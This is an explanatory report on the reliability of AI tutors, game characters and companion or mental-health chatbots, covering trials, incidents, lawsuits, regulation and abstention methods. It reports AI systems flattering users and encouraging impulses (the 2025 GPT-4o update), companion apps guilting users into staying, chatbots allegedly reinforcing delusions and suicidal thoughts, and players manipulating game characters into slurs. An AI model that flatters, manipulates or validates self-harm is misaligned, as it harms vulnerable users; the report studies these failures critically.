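In *Tutor CoPilot*, Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) tested a tool that advises human tutors. When a pupil makes a mistake in a chat session, the tutor can press a button to see three suggested replies. The tutor can edit them, ask for others or ignore them. The trial randomly assigned 783 tutors to work with or without the tool, and followed 1,013 pupils in grades 3 to 6, most of them from low-income families.

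Pupils whose tutors had the tool were 4 percentage points more likely to pass the short test at the end of a lesson. The gain was up to 9 points for pupils of the lowest-rated tutors. Tutors with the tool asked more probing questions and gave less generic praise. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar pattern among customer support agents, where the least skilled gained the most. But the tutors used the tool only about once per session on average, and some complained that its language was too advanced for the pupils' grade. Pupils saw only the suggestions that a tutor had chosen, so the trial provides little evidence about how the model would do alone.

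A trial by Google and the British education company Eedi came closer to unattended use, since the model wrote the replies and tutors approved them. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes the trial, which involved 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five schools. When a pupil in the tutoring group got a math question wrong, the platform randomly assigned either a human tutor or LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching. Seventeen qualified teachers tutored the pupils and checked LearnLM's drafts. Pupils outside the tutoring group received only a prewritten hint.

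| Pupils who answered correctly | Written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM, with a tutor checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same question again | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| The first question on the next topic | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The 5.5-point advantage over human tutors on the next topic is uncertain, with a 95% interval from a 1.4-point loss to a 12.4-point gain. LearnLM also started with unusually good information, since it received the pupil's wrong answer and a written explanation of the misunderstanding behind it.

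The tutors approved 74.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts unchanged. They later reviewed the 926 drafts they had edited or rewritten and found five factual errors and nothing harmful. The company partners put the error rate at 0.1%, but the review would have missed any errors in the drafts the tutors had approved unchanged.

Experts sometimes approve AI errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in AI ratings of teaching videos, and experts caught 44% of them and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. If Eedi's tutors caught factual errors at the same rate, they would have approved about six in addition to those they caught, and 0.3% of drafts would have contained a factual error. Rating a video is more subjective than checking a math explanation, so the tutors may have caught a larger share.

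The tutors' main reason for changing drafts was pace, not factual errors. About 44% of the edits adjusted the pace, often because LearnLM kept asking questions after the pupil had understood and wanted to move on. Another 20% changed the tone. Without the tutors, pupils would have received all 926 of these drafts. Most of the drafts were true, but some pupils would have become frustrated and stopped trying. A test that counts false statements would miss this kind of failure.

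### Trials without a human reviewer

Two large trials in 2026 let the model's replies go straight to learners. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 6,000 middle-school pupils in and around Chattanooga, Tennessee, who practiced math in class on NUMI, a platform with videos, exercises and worked solutions. The researchers randomly decided which pupils got an AI tutor that appeared beside the exercise and avoided giving direct answers, and which pupils had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on. This "mastery" rule makes copying an answer less useful because the next question is different.

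Pupils with the AI tutor completed fewer questions and spent about 1.6 minutes longer on each one, but they were more likely to get the next attempt right after a mistake. A week later, pupils with both the AI tutor and the mastery rule scored about three points higher on the first type of exercise they practiced than those with the mastery rule alone, though the difference was only marginally significant. The mastery rule raised the share of pupils who got three questions right in a row by nearly 29 points, but by itself it had no clear effect on later test scores.

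The adults in *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) had less protection. This study from the company Handshake AI gave them an hour to prepare for the GRE, a graduate school admissions test. Some had a human tutor on a video call, some chatted with one of 13 AI tutors, and a control group watched unrelated videos. The AI tutors had only brief instructions, and they decided what to teach and wrote both the practice problems and the answer keys.

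Among 2,383 participants, those with an AI tutor gained about six percentage points more than the control group, or 1.5 to 2 more correct answers out of 27. Those with human tutors gained 0.6 points more on average than those with AI tutors, a difference small enough to count as equivalent in the study. The results were also equivalent for the math section alone, but inconclusive for the verbal section. The cheapest model cost about seven cents per session.

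These gains reflect any mistakes the tutors made. If wrong explanations had misled many learners, test scores should have been lower. So the results are decent evidence that an unattended tutor can help the average learner despite its errors. They are weaker evidence about individuals, because a tutor could raise the average by three points while teaching one pupil in 50 a false rule, and that pupil would have no way of knowing.

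The two trials also differed in how answers were marked. NUMI's own exercise software did the marking, with or without the AI tutor, so a pupil who followed bad advice would soon see their answer marked wrong. In StudentBench, the model marked students against its own answer key. Students could dispute the key's answer, and did so for about 11% of the math problems from GPT-5.4 mini, the model with the most disputes. They may have disputed some correct answers and accepted some wrong ones. A faulty key is particularly bad for learners because it marks them wrong for using a correct method.

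Neither trial is much like a child using a chatbot alone at home. The Tennessee pupils were in class, and *StudentBench* excluded sessions in which students made little effort or kept switching to other browser tabs. Math also suits these systems because a program can check the answer, whereas errors are harder to find in subjects that depend on interpretation. The University of Wollongong's *Researchers created a chatbot to help teach a university law class* describes a chatbot that kept giving law students inaccurate and misleading feedback.

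### When does a game character's mistake matter?

If a blacksmith in a fantasy game says the king died 40 years ago and an innkeeper says 50, players may not notice, or may decide that the blacksmith is lying. Nobody will rely on the date outside the game, and players can usually reload an earlier save if the conversation spoils something. This is why Dale thought GPT-3 was fine for game dialogue.

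A false hint does more harm. If a character says that the key to a locked tower is at the bottom of a well, and the key isn't there, the player can't tell the false hint from a difficult puzzle and may search for an hour before giving up on the game. A studio can give the model the key's real location and tell it how much to reveal, much as the teachers in Turkey gave GPT Tutor the solutions.

Other replies are harmful even if the player knows that the character is fictional. *AI Dungeon*, a text adventure made by Latitude, used GPT-3 to write the whole story in response to whatever the player typed. In 2021, it emerged that some players were using the game to write sexual stories involving children. Latitude added a filter, and players complained that it flagged harmless phrases such as "8-year-old laptop". They also objected that staff might read their private stories. Filtering was difficult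 because the game was made entirely of text, which left Latitude few other ways to limit what happened in it.

In May 2025, Epic Games added a talking Darth Vader to *Fortnite*, a shooting game popular with children. According to GamesRadar+'s *Fortnite adds a generative AI Darth Vader*, the character used technology from Google and the voice company ElevenLabs. It spoke in the voice of James Earl Jones, the original actor, who had died the year before. Jones's family had agreed to this and said in a statement published by The Walt Disney Company that he wanted "fans of all ages" to keep enjoying the character.

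The update went live at 7 a.m. Eastern time. By 8:30, according to PC Gamer's *Fortnite added an AI-powered Darth Vader* (2025), people were sharing a clip in which Vader swore. A streamer had cursed at him while asking what he ate, and Vader repeated the curse to disapprove of it. The disapproval suited the character, but he still swore in Jones's voice. PinkNews' *Fortnite issues fix after players make AI-powered Darth Vader use homophobic slurs* (2025) reported that players also got him to use homophobic and racist slurs.

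Epic said it fixed the swearing within 30 minutes of it happening in the game. Parents could switch the feature off, and EpicFlix's *AI-Powered Darth Vader in Fortnite Sparks Controversy with Inappropriate Responses* reports that children under 13 needed a parent's permission and that players could report bad replies. These measures protect children from hearing such lines, but they don't protect the actor's reputation once a clip has spread.

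The same problem continued in August 2026, when the developer Spiral AI warned players of a chat game based on the *Atelier Ryza* series not to trick its character into giving explicit replies. *Atelier Ryza AI Chat RPG devs issue warning against players* (Zotomayor, 2026) reports that the warning also covered players who extracted the game's files. A warning may discourage some people, but it doesn't stop the tricks from working.

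### Limiting actions instead of words

Studios can control what a character does much more tightly than what it says. Suppose a language model plays a shopkeeper who sells a potion that normally costs 100 gold. The model writes the dialogue and can request a sale. Ordinary code then checks that the potion is in stock, that the player has enough gold and that the price is between 80 and 120. A player may talk the shopkeeper into promising the potion for nothing, but the sale won't go through. However clever their wording, players can save at most 20 gold per potion, because the code checks only the sale, not the conversation.

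A speech filter can't offer a similar guarantee, because a character can say an unlimited number of things, while a game has a short list of possible actions. If players provoke 10,000 offensive lines a day and a filter catches 99% of them, 100 still get through. Players who enjoy defeating the filter will also keep looking for wording that gets past it.

Vader may have shown why it matters to limit what a chatbot character can do. Dark Horizons mentions a post alleging that he "eliminated" players on his own side for calling him "daddy". If that happened, a rule that the character can't harm teammates would have prevented it, whatever players called him.

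Action limits don't stop a character from saying it has done something it hasn't. The shopkeeper might announce that the potion is now in the player's bag when it isn't, which is the same kind of false success that Advani counted in airline support. In the game, though, the player opens the bag and sees at once that it's empty. Action limits also don't help when the words themselves are harmful, as with slurs in a real actor's voice. A studio that can't accept any risk of that has to approve the character's lines in advance, and gives up most of the benefit of generating them.

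### Which mistakes can be noticed and undone?

| Mistake | Does the user notice? | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| A tutor explains a concept wrongly | Rarely | Yes, if a teacher or test finds it in time |
| A tutor gives the answer away | The pupil notices, but may not see it as a problem | Yes, with unaided practice before the exam |
| A character contradicts the story | Sometimes | Usually, and it seldom matters |
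| A character gives a false hint | After wasting some time | The studio can correct the hint, but the time is lost |
| A character breaks the game's rules | Usually at once | Usually, by reloading or starting a new round |
| A character says something offensive | At once | No, because others can share a recording |

In tutoring, the worst mistakes are hard to notice but fairly easy to correct once found. A school can look for them by testing pupils without the chatbot a week or so later, as the Tennessee trial did, instead of relying on practice scores or on what pupils think they have learned. A game studio will hear about its worst mistakes within hours, but too late to undo them, so it has to do more of its checking before release.

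Some game characters are also designed for long, personal conversations. A lonely player may take such a character's advice seriously, so a bad reply can do harm even though the setting is fictional.

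## What happens in companion and mental-health chatbots?

People talk to three kinds of chatbot about loneliness, grief and suicidal thoughts. Treatment tools such as Therabot and Woebot aim to reduce symptoms of conditions such as depression. Companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI offer a friend, a partner or a fictional character to talk to. General assistants such as ChatGPT help with many tasks, from recipes to code, and some users also confide in them.

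Someone who can't sleep might send the same message to any companion or mental-health chatbot. These products differ mainly in what their makers promise, which affects who has tested the replies and which rules apply.

### Bad replies with nothing false in them

A chatbot can fail a distressed person badly without saying anything false. It can miss a sign of crisis and cheerfully answer a practical question whose purpose a friend would have guessed. It can also go along with a delusion. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) gives the example of a user who hasn't slept for two nights and enthusiastically says they can drive 24 hours a day because they are invincible. OpenAI admitted that ChatGPT might treat this as play, ask curious questions and subtly reinforce the belief.

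Dependence on a chatbot develops more slowly. A user who says the chatbot understands her better than her friends do will probably enjoy hearing that it will always be there for her. One such reply does little harm, but she might end up with fewer friends if she keeps getting them for a year.

Users often like these replies, so their ratings can be misleading. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it flatter people and encourage their impulses. The update had done well in the company's automated tests, and users in a small trial had seemed to prefer it, although some expert testers thought it felt slightly off. OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed to the problem.

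Even experts disagree about which replies are bad. When clinicians rated ChatGPT's replies to people in distress as desirable or undesirable, they agreed with each other 71–77% of the time, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). If every reply has a right verdict and each clinician independently reaches it with the same probability, 74% agreement would mean that each clinician is right about 85% of the time. A company that grades its detector against one clinician's verdicts therefore can't tell whether a disagreement is the detector's error or the clinician's.

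### A million users, a thousand in crisis

Suppose that 1,000 of an app's million users are in crisis. A detector that catches 90% of them finds 900 and misses 100. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,000 users, it raises 9,990 false alarms, so only about one flag in 12 is for a person in crisis.

If staff spend five minutes on each flag, they need about 900 hours, or an hour for each person they find. A second detector with the same error rates can reduce the misses or the false alarms, but not both.

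| Rule for flagging a user | In crisis and caught | In crisis and missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector flags | 900 | 100 | 9,990 |
| Either of two detectors flags | 990 | 10 | about 19,900 |
| Both detectors flag | 810 | 190 | about 100 |

The last two rows assume that the detectors make independent errors. They probably don't, because a person who hides their distress is hard for either one to spot.

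The same detector's flags would be right far more often in a treatment tool, where more of the users are in crisis. If 5% of a million users were in crisis, it would catch 45,000 people and raise 9,500 false alarms, so 83% of its flags would be right. If a vendor gets this figure by testing the detector on patients with depression, the share of correct flags will be much lower in a companion app.

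OpenAI's estimates suggest that the hypothetical crisis rate is realistic. In October 2025, the company estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or 1,500 per million, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, with some overlap between the groups.

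These rates are hard to measure for the same reason that crises are hard to detect. If OpenAI had counted the flags from the detector in the example, it would have found signs of suicidal planning in about 1.1% of users, more than seven times the true rate. So its system must raise far fewer false alarms, or OpenAI must correct for them. OpenAI acknowledges the difficulty and warns that small differences in measurement can change its figures a lot. It doesn't publish the share of crises that its system misses, and the 0.15% also leaves out people who never mention their plans.

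The number of false alarms a company can accept depends on how it responds to a flag. Showing a helpline number to 9,990 people who don't need it is a minor nuisance. Sending the police to their homes would do serious harm, and some people would stop confiding in the app. In August 2025, OpenAI passed conversations about harming others to human reviewers, who could contact the police if the danger was imminent. It didn't refer self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy. The next month, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025), the company began routing some conversations with signs of acute distress to reasoning models, which it said applied safety guidelines more consistently. A distressed user might therefore be moved to a better model without a person getting involved.

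In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI. Their complaint alleges that the company's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that nobody stepped in. OpenAI replied in court that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Both statements could be true, in which case the detector worked but the response to it was inadequate.

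### How good are the replies?

Moore and colleagues (2025), in *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses*, asked whether a language model could replace a therapist. They sent models and commercial therapy bots a few messages showing symptoms such as delusions, mania and suicidal thoughts. In one message, the writer claimed to be dead and wondered why everyone was acting normally. A commercial bot confirmed the delusion by offering sympathy for the difficult feelings that can follow passing away.

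Licensed therapists responded appropriately to 93% of the messages, and the therapy bots to fewer than 60%. Models also expressed stigma toward people with some conditions. Larger and newer models had the same problems. The percentages are rough because there were so few messages, and the models, which included GPT-4o, are now old.

Moore and colleagues also argue that a therapeutic relationship requires human qualities, such as an identity and a stake in the outcome, and conclude that language models should not replace therapists. Better models wouldn't remove this objection. Someone who accepts it might still want a model to help a therapist, or to help a person who can't get one.

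OpenAI reported large improvements in October 2025, after more than 170 clinicians had helped it revise ChatGPT's behavior.

| Subject | Automated test, August version of GPT-5 | Automated test, October version | Fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 27% | 92% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | 42% |

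The tests used deliberately difficult conversations, so a score of 91% doesn't mean that ChatGPT mishandles 9% of ordinary conversations about suicide. The automated scores are probably also too high for the new version, because OpenAI used the same written guides to train the model and to grade it. The clinicians saw smaller gains, although they compared the new model with an older one.

OpenAI estimated that, in real conversations, replies falling short of its guidelines became 65% less common for the first two subjects and about 80% less common for emotional reliance, but it gave no absolute rates. A 65% reduction could be from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%. For a user in crisis, the difference between those rates matters more than the percentage reduction.

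### What changes over a long conversation?

OpenAI said in August 2025 that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions" because parts of the model's safety training may degrade. For example, ChatGPT might suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but give an answer that breaks its rules many messages later. The company also said that its filters had let through some content they should have blocked, usually because they rated it as less severe than it was.

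A likely reason is that each reply builds on the earlier ones, as with the recurring errors in HalluHard's three-turn conversations. If the model has spent two hours agreeing warmly with someone, its most natural next reply is more of the same. A distressed user may also change gradually, first complaining about a bad week, then saying nobody understands them, and later asking whether their family would manage without them. A filter that compares each message with the one before will find no sudden change.

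Anthropic tested how often two versions of Claude responded appropriately to users at risk of suicide or self-harm. Its figures, from December 2025, show how much a test's length can affect the result.

| Test | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A single message with a clear risk | 97.2% | 98.6% |
| A simulated conversation of several turns | 56% | 86% |
| Taking over a real conversation that an older model had begun | 36% | 70% |

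The two models perform nearly equally well on single messages, but the older one failed about three times as often in simulated conversations. The last test is especially hard because it uses conversations that users had sent Anthropic as feedback, and the new model had to correct the course an older model had set. Anthropic has since replaced both models, so the figures are better evidence about how to test a chatbot than about current products.

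OpenAI reported in October 2025 that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in a set of difficult long conversations. It had chosen these conversations because models were likely to fail in them, so the result was real progress since August. But some people talk to a chatbot every day for months, and a problem can build up over many separate conversations. OpenAI said in August that it was still researching how to make a model remember in a new chat that the user had expressed suicidal intent in an earlier one.

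### Therabot: good results with staff reading everything

The best evidence that a generative chatbot can treat mental illness comes from a trial at Dartmouth College. Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, used advertisements on Meta's platforms to recruit 210 adults with depression, generalized anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned 106 of them to get access to Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy, and the other 104 to a waiting list.

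After four weeks, depression scores fell by 6.1 points on a 27-point scale in the Therabot group and by 2.6 in the waiting-list group. Anxiety and eating-disorder symptoms also improved more with Therabot, and the differences remained after eight weeks. Participants used it for about six hours on average, often late at night, and nearly 75% were getting no other treatment, according to ScienceBlog.

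The trial compared Therabot with a waiting list. People on the list knew they were getting no treatment, and participants rated their own symptoms, so the trial can't show that Therabot works better than a self-help book or than six hours of friendly conversation with any chatbot. But the waiting list is the right comparison for someone who would otherwise get no help. Nicholas Jacobson, the study's senior author, says in Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) that the US has about 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider.

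Therabot's replies went straight to users, but staff read them afterwards. MedPath's *First clinical trial shows AI therapy bot effective for depression and anxiety* reports that Jacobson personally monitored all the messages. Staff contacted participants 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply, for example when Therabot had given medical advice.

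A research team can handle thirteen corrections among 106 people. At the same rate, a million users would need more than 120,000 corrections, and somebody would have to read every message to find them. Heinz concluded that no generative AI agent was ready to work fully autonomously in mental health care. The trial's results reflect the combined work of the chatbot and its supervisors. Without the supervisors, most participants might have done equally well, but a few of the 28 incidents could have ended badly, and harm that rare would be hard to measure in a trial of this size.

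### Do companion apps help lonely people?

In a series of experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos. In a 2024 survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, 30 of them (3%) said without prompting that the app had stopped them from acting on suicidal thoughts. The survey had no comparison group and reached only people who used the app, so it can't show how many lives Replika saved or harmed. But if an app saved even three of those 30 people, banning it would take away a valuable benefit.

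In a 2025 study, researchers at MIT and OpenAI had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it most each day reported more loneliness, more emotional dependence and less contact with other people. The researchers randomly assigned the type of conversation and whether people typed or spoke, but not how long each person used the chatbot, so lonelier people may simply have used it more.

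A company can also make users dependent on purpose to keep them in its app. In another 2025 study, De Freitas and colleagues examined how companion apps replied when users said goodbye. More than a third of the replies used tactics to keep users there, such as making them feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. In experiments, such replies made people send up to 14 times as many messages after saying goodbye, mostly out of curiosity or anger. A company that measured only time spent in the app would count these replies as a success.

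### Woebot and Tessa

Woebot, which appeared in 2017, avoided many of these risks because people had written every line. It taught exercises from cognitive behavioral therapy, a common treatment that helps people question unhelpful thoughts. In a two-week trial with 70 young adults, depression symptoms fell more among Woebot users than among those given an e-book on depression.

Woebot could still pick the wrong scripted reply. In 2018, the BBC sent it a message in which a fictional 12-year-old reported sexual abuse. The bot replied that this showed how much the child cared about connection, and called that beautiful. The reply was presumably appropriate for the conversation its writer had in mind.

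Woebot's app closed on June 30, 2025, after about 1.5 million people had used it. Founder Alison Darcy told the health news site STAT that it closed mainly because meeting the requirements of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was costly and difficult. She wanted to use large language models, and the FDA had no established way to approve them.

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, also had a scripted chatbot, Tessa, which led people through a prevention program. A trial with 700 women at risk of eating disorders had found that it reduced their concerns about weight and shape. In 2023, NEDA announced that it would close its human helpline and planned to keep offering Tessa.

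At the end of May, Sharon Maxwell, an activist who had recovered from an eating disorder, posted that Tessa had given her advice on dieting and losing weight. NEDA took Tessa offline. Cass, the company that ran Tessa, had added generative AI to it in a system upgrade. NEDA and the researchers who had designed the program said they hadn't known about this, and Cass said its contract allowed the change.

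The women in the trial had used a different product from the one that answered Maxwell, though both were called Tessa. NEDA said that it hadn't seen such replies before and that more than 2,500 people had used Tessa. That isn't very reassuring, because someone in the middle of an eating disorder might have welcomed the diet tips rather than reported them. Maxwell recognized the advice as harmful because she had recovered.

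### The cases against Character.AI

Character.AI lets users talk to millions of characters, most of which other users created. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. She alleged that he died by suicide as a result of extensive and intimate conversations with the app's chatbots (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*).

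In May 2025, a federal judge let most of the claims proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. According to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, a court filing of January 7, 2026 showed a settlement with all the defendants, who also settled four other cases. The case never reached a jury, and no court decided whether the company was liable.

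Character.AI stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations in November 2025. It filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, and its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds" (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, 2026). Two days later, a coalition of state attorneys general told the bankruptcy court that any sale had to address safety and privacy problems. They said the company had marketed its chatbots as harmless entertainment while knowing of serious risks, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

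Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the auction for the Character.ai platform with a bid of just over $32 million. Investors had valued Character.ai at more than $1 billion in 2023. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) states that the buyer will keep the app running and won't receive the accounts or data of users under 18. The court had scheduled a hearing on the sale for December 7 and 8.

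Bankruptcy generally halts private lawsuits against a company, and anyone with an unpaid claim has to share what is left with the other creditors. Liability may therefore not deter a small company from taking a large risk, since it could cause far more harm than it could ever pay for.

### The cases against OpenAI

In February 2026, a California court consolidated twelve cases against OpenAI in San Francisco, including the Raine family's. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information about harming themselves, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The motion behind the order discussed eight of the cases, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reports. Five of these concerned the deaths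 of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. Age checks and parental controls would not have protected the three adults.

A separate federal lawsuit concerns a murder-suicide by a man whose delusions ChatGPT allegedly encouraged. The judge let the suit proceed alongside a similar state case, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. The judge ruled on whether the two cases overlapped too much, not on whether OpenAI had done anything wrong.

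More lawsuits followed in October. Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal advocacy group, announced a case over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old with no history of mental illness. His family alleges that, over three months, ChatGPT drew him into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. If so, a detector that looked for a troubled history or an early cry for help might have found neither. In other cases, two adults allege that months of conversation with ChatGPT led to psychosis. These are the plaintiffs' accounts, and it is very hard to know what one person would have done without the chatbot.

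On October 14, the attorneys general of eight states also sued OpenAI. Florida had sued in June, and a federal judge returned that case to state court in September, according to *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (Dickerson, 2026). The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of saying its products were safe when they weren't, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The states also cite the models' flattery and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company manipulates users and builds dependence.

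The states may have an easier task than the families, because a state can compare what OpenAI told the public with what it knew, while a family has to connect particular replies with a particular death. OpenAI's unusually candid statement about long conversations is likely to matter in both kinds of case, because it shows that the company knew about the weakness by August 2025.

### New rules for companions, and the FDA

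New York's law on AI companions took effect on November 5, 2025. Operators must have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring users to crisis services. They must also remind users at the start of a conversation, and every three hours if it continues, that they aren't talking to a human. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

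California's SB 243, in effect since January 1, 2026, also requires operators to have a protocol for suicidal content, which they must publish. Every three hours, operators must remind users they know to be minors to take a break, and they must take steps to keep sexually explicit material from them. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The law exempts customer-service bots, and game characters that can't discuss mental health, self-harm, sex or topics unrelated to the game.

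Neither law sets a minimum detection rate, so an operator could comply by following a protocol that works poorly. From July 2027, SB 243 will also require operators to report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. The app with a million users would report 10,890 referrals if it referred everyone its detector flagged. That count would leave out the 100 people the detector missed, and a worse detector with more false alarms would raise it, making the operator look more active.

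Reminding users every three hours that a companion isn't human is also a weak remedy for dependence. Most people who are attached to a companion already know this, and someone who talks to one for two hours every night would never see the reminder.

The FDA treats software as a medical device if the company intends it to diagnose or treat a condition, and the agency can then demand evidence that it is safe and works. On November 6, 2025, the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee how it should assess generative devices for mental health, none of which it had yet authorized. It described a hypothetical chatbot that a doctor prescribes to an adult with depression, then asked how the risks would change if people could get it without a prescription or if the patient were a child. Committee members discussed human oversight, plans for emergencies and monitoring after release. The committee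 only gives advice, so the meeting changed no rules.

A company that calls its product a companion or an assistant can usually avoid this process, even if many of its users are depressed. Woebot's makers wanted to offer treatment and faced the cost of proving that it worked. By the time they closed the app, far more people were confiding in ChatGPT, which never had to pass such a review.

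## How can a product be designed to fail gracefully?

Some designs, such as declining to answer, depend on a detector for mistakes, while others, such as a cap on refunds, limit the harm even from mistakes that go undetected.

### Answering only when confident enough

In selective answering, the chatbot scores its confidence in each reply and sends only those above a threshold. A higher threshold lets fewer errors through, but the chatbot also answers fewer questions.

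*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) measured this trade-off on seven small, older models, using semantic entropy as the score. One of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, got 27% wrong when it answered every question in a common-sense set.

| Limit on wrong answers, as a share of answers given | Questions answered |
|---|---|
| 20% | 87% |
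| 15% | 77% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 5% | 39% |

A weaker model, Vicuna 7B, got 41% of the questions wrong. In 100 trials, the procedure never found a threshold that would meet the 5% limit.

Even with a perfect confidence score, a model that makes too many errors must decline some requests. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives the minimum. If a model gets a share μ of requests wrong, then to keep errors to a share α of its answers it must decline at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of requests. For the illustrative company, with 5% errors and a limit of 2.5%, the minimum is only 2.6%. The best model on the banking test fails 48.7% of tasks, so it would have to decline at least 47% to meet the same limit. Real confidence scores are imperfect, so both figures would be much higher in practice.

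### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

Conformal methods use a labeled sample to choose the threshold, and they come with a mathematical limit on the error rate. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, apply one to chatbots that decline:

1. Collect n requests and label the chatbot's reply to each as right or wrong.
2. Give each reply a confidence score, such as the number of repeated samples that agree with it.
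3. For each possible threshold, count the wrong replies that the chatbot would have sent. Call this number w.
4. Choose the lowest threshold at which (w + 1)/(n + 1) is no higher than the acceptable error rate.

Suppose the company labels 999 conversations, finds 50 wrong replies and wants to send wrong replies to at most 2% of customers.

| Threshold | Replies sent | Wrong replies sent (w) | (w + 1)/(n + 1) |
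|---|---|---|---|
| None | 999 | 50 | 5.1% |
| 0.5 | 900 | 31 | 3.2% |
| 0.7 | 800 | 19 | 2.0% |
| 0.8 | 700 | 13 | 1.4% |

The company chooses 0.7 and gives up about a fifth of its coverage. The formula adds 1 to w in case the chatbot would also get the next request wrong. If that request comes from the same source as the sample, it is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, and the chatbot would send wrong replies to at most 20 of those.

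Strict limits require large samples, because (w + 1)/(n + 1) can't fall below 1/(n + 1). A 2% limit requires at least 49 labeled conversations, and a 0.01% limit requires at least 9,999.

The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds, because the 2% is a share of all requests, including those the chatbot doesn't answer. Of the replies customers receive, 19 in 800 (2.4%) are wrong. A chatbot that answered only a tenth of requests could meet the same limit with a fifth of its answers wrong. Dong and Shinnou instead limit the error rate among the answers, as does *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026).

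The limit also applies to an average over all the samples the company might have drawn, as *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) points out, so an unlucky sample can produce a threshold that is too low. Dong and Shinnou's method keeps the chance of this below a chosen level, but it has to be stricter. With between 60 and 350 answered cases for calibration, *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) needed an observed error rate below about 2–3% to be 90% sure that the true rate was below 5%.

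A limit on the average failure rate does not protect every group of users. An app could meet a 0.1% limit even if all its failures fell on 1% of its users. A company can calculate a separate threshold for each group, but only for groups it can identify in advance.

### Limiting false alarms instead

*Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (Li, Magesh and Veeravalli, 2025) combines several detectors, because one that works well on one model may do badly on another. The method starts with a sample of questions that the model answers correctly. For each new question, it calculates a p-value for each detector, which measures how unusual the detector's score would be for a correct answer. If only four of 999 correctly answered questions scored at least as high as the new one, the p-value is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.5%.

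Using several detectors raises the chance of a false alarm, so the method requires stronger evidence from each. With four detectors and a 10% limit on false alarms, it flags a question if the lowest p-value is below about 1.2%, the second lowest below 2.4%, the third below 3.6% or the highest below 4.8%.

On four older models, the combined method caught 57–71% of likely hallucinations in one dataset and 82–91% in another, at a false-alarm rate of 10%. The researchers reached that rate by adjusting the cutoffs instead of relying on the formula. One of the individual detectors caught 73% in its best test and 30% in its worst.

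The guarantee covers only false alarms, since the sample contains no wrong answers. It can limit how many needless handoffs staff receive, but not how many bad replies reach customers.

### Conversations and changing conditions

A limit on errors per reply gives a weaker guarantee over a whole conversation. If each of ten replies has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error can be as high as 10%. *Adaptive Stopping for Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (2026) divides the allowed error rate among the turns. A 2% limit on a ten-turn conversation could become 0.2% per turn, which would require at least 499 labeled examples of each turn under the formula above. *Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) instead calibrates on whole conversations, which allows each turn to depend on earlier ones.

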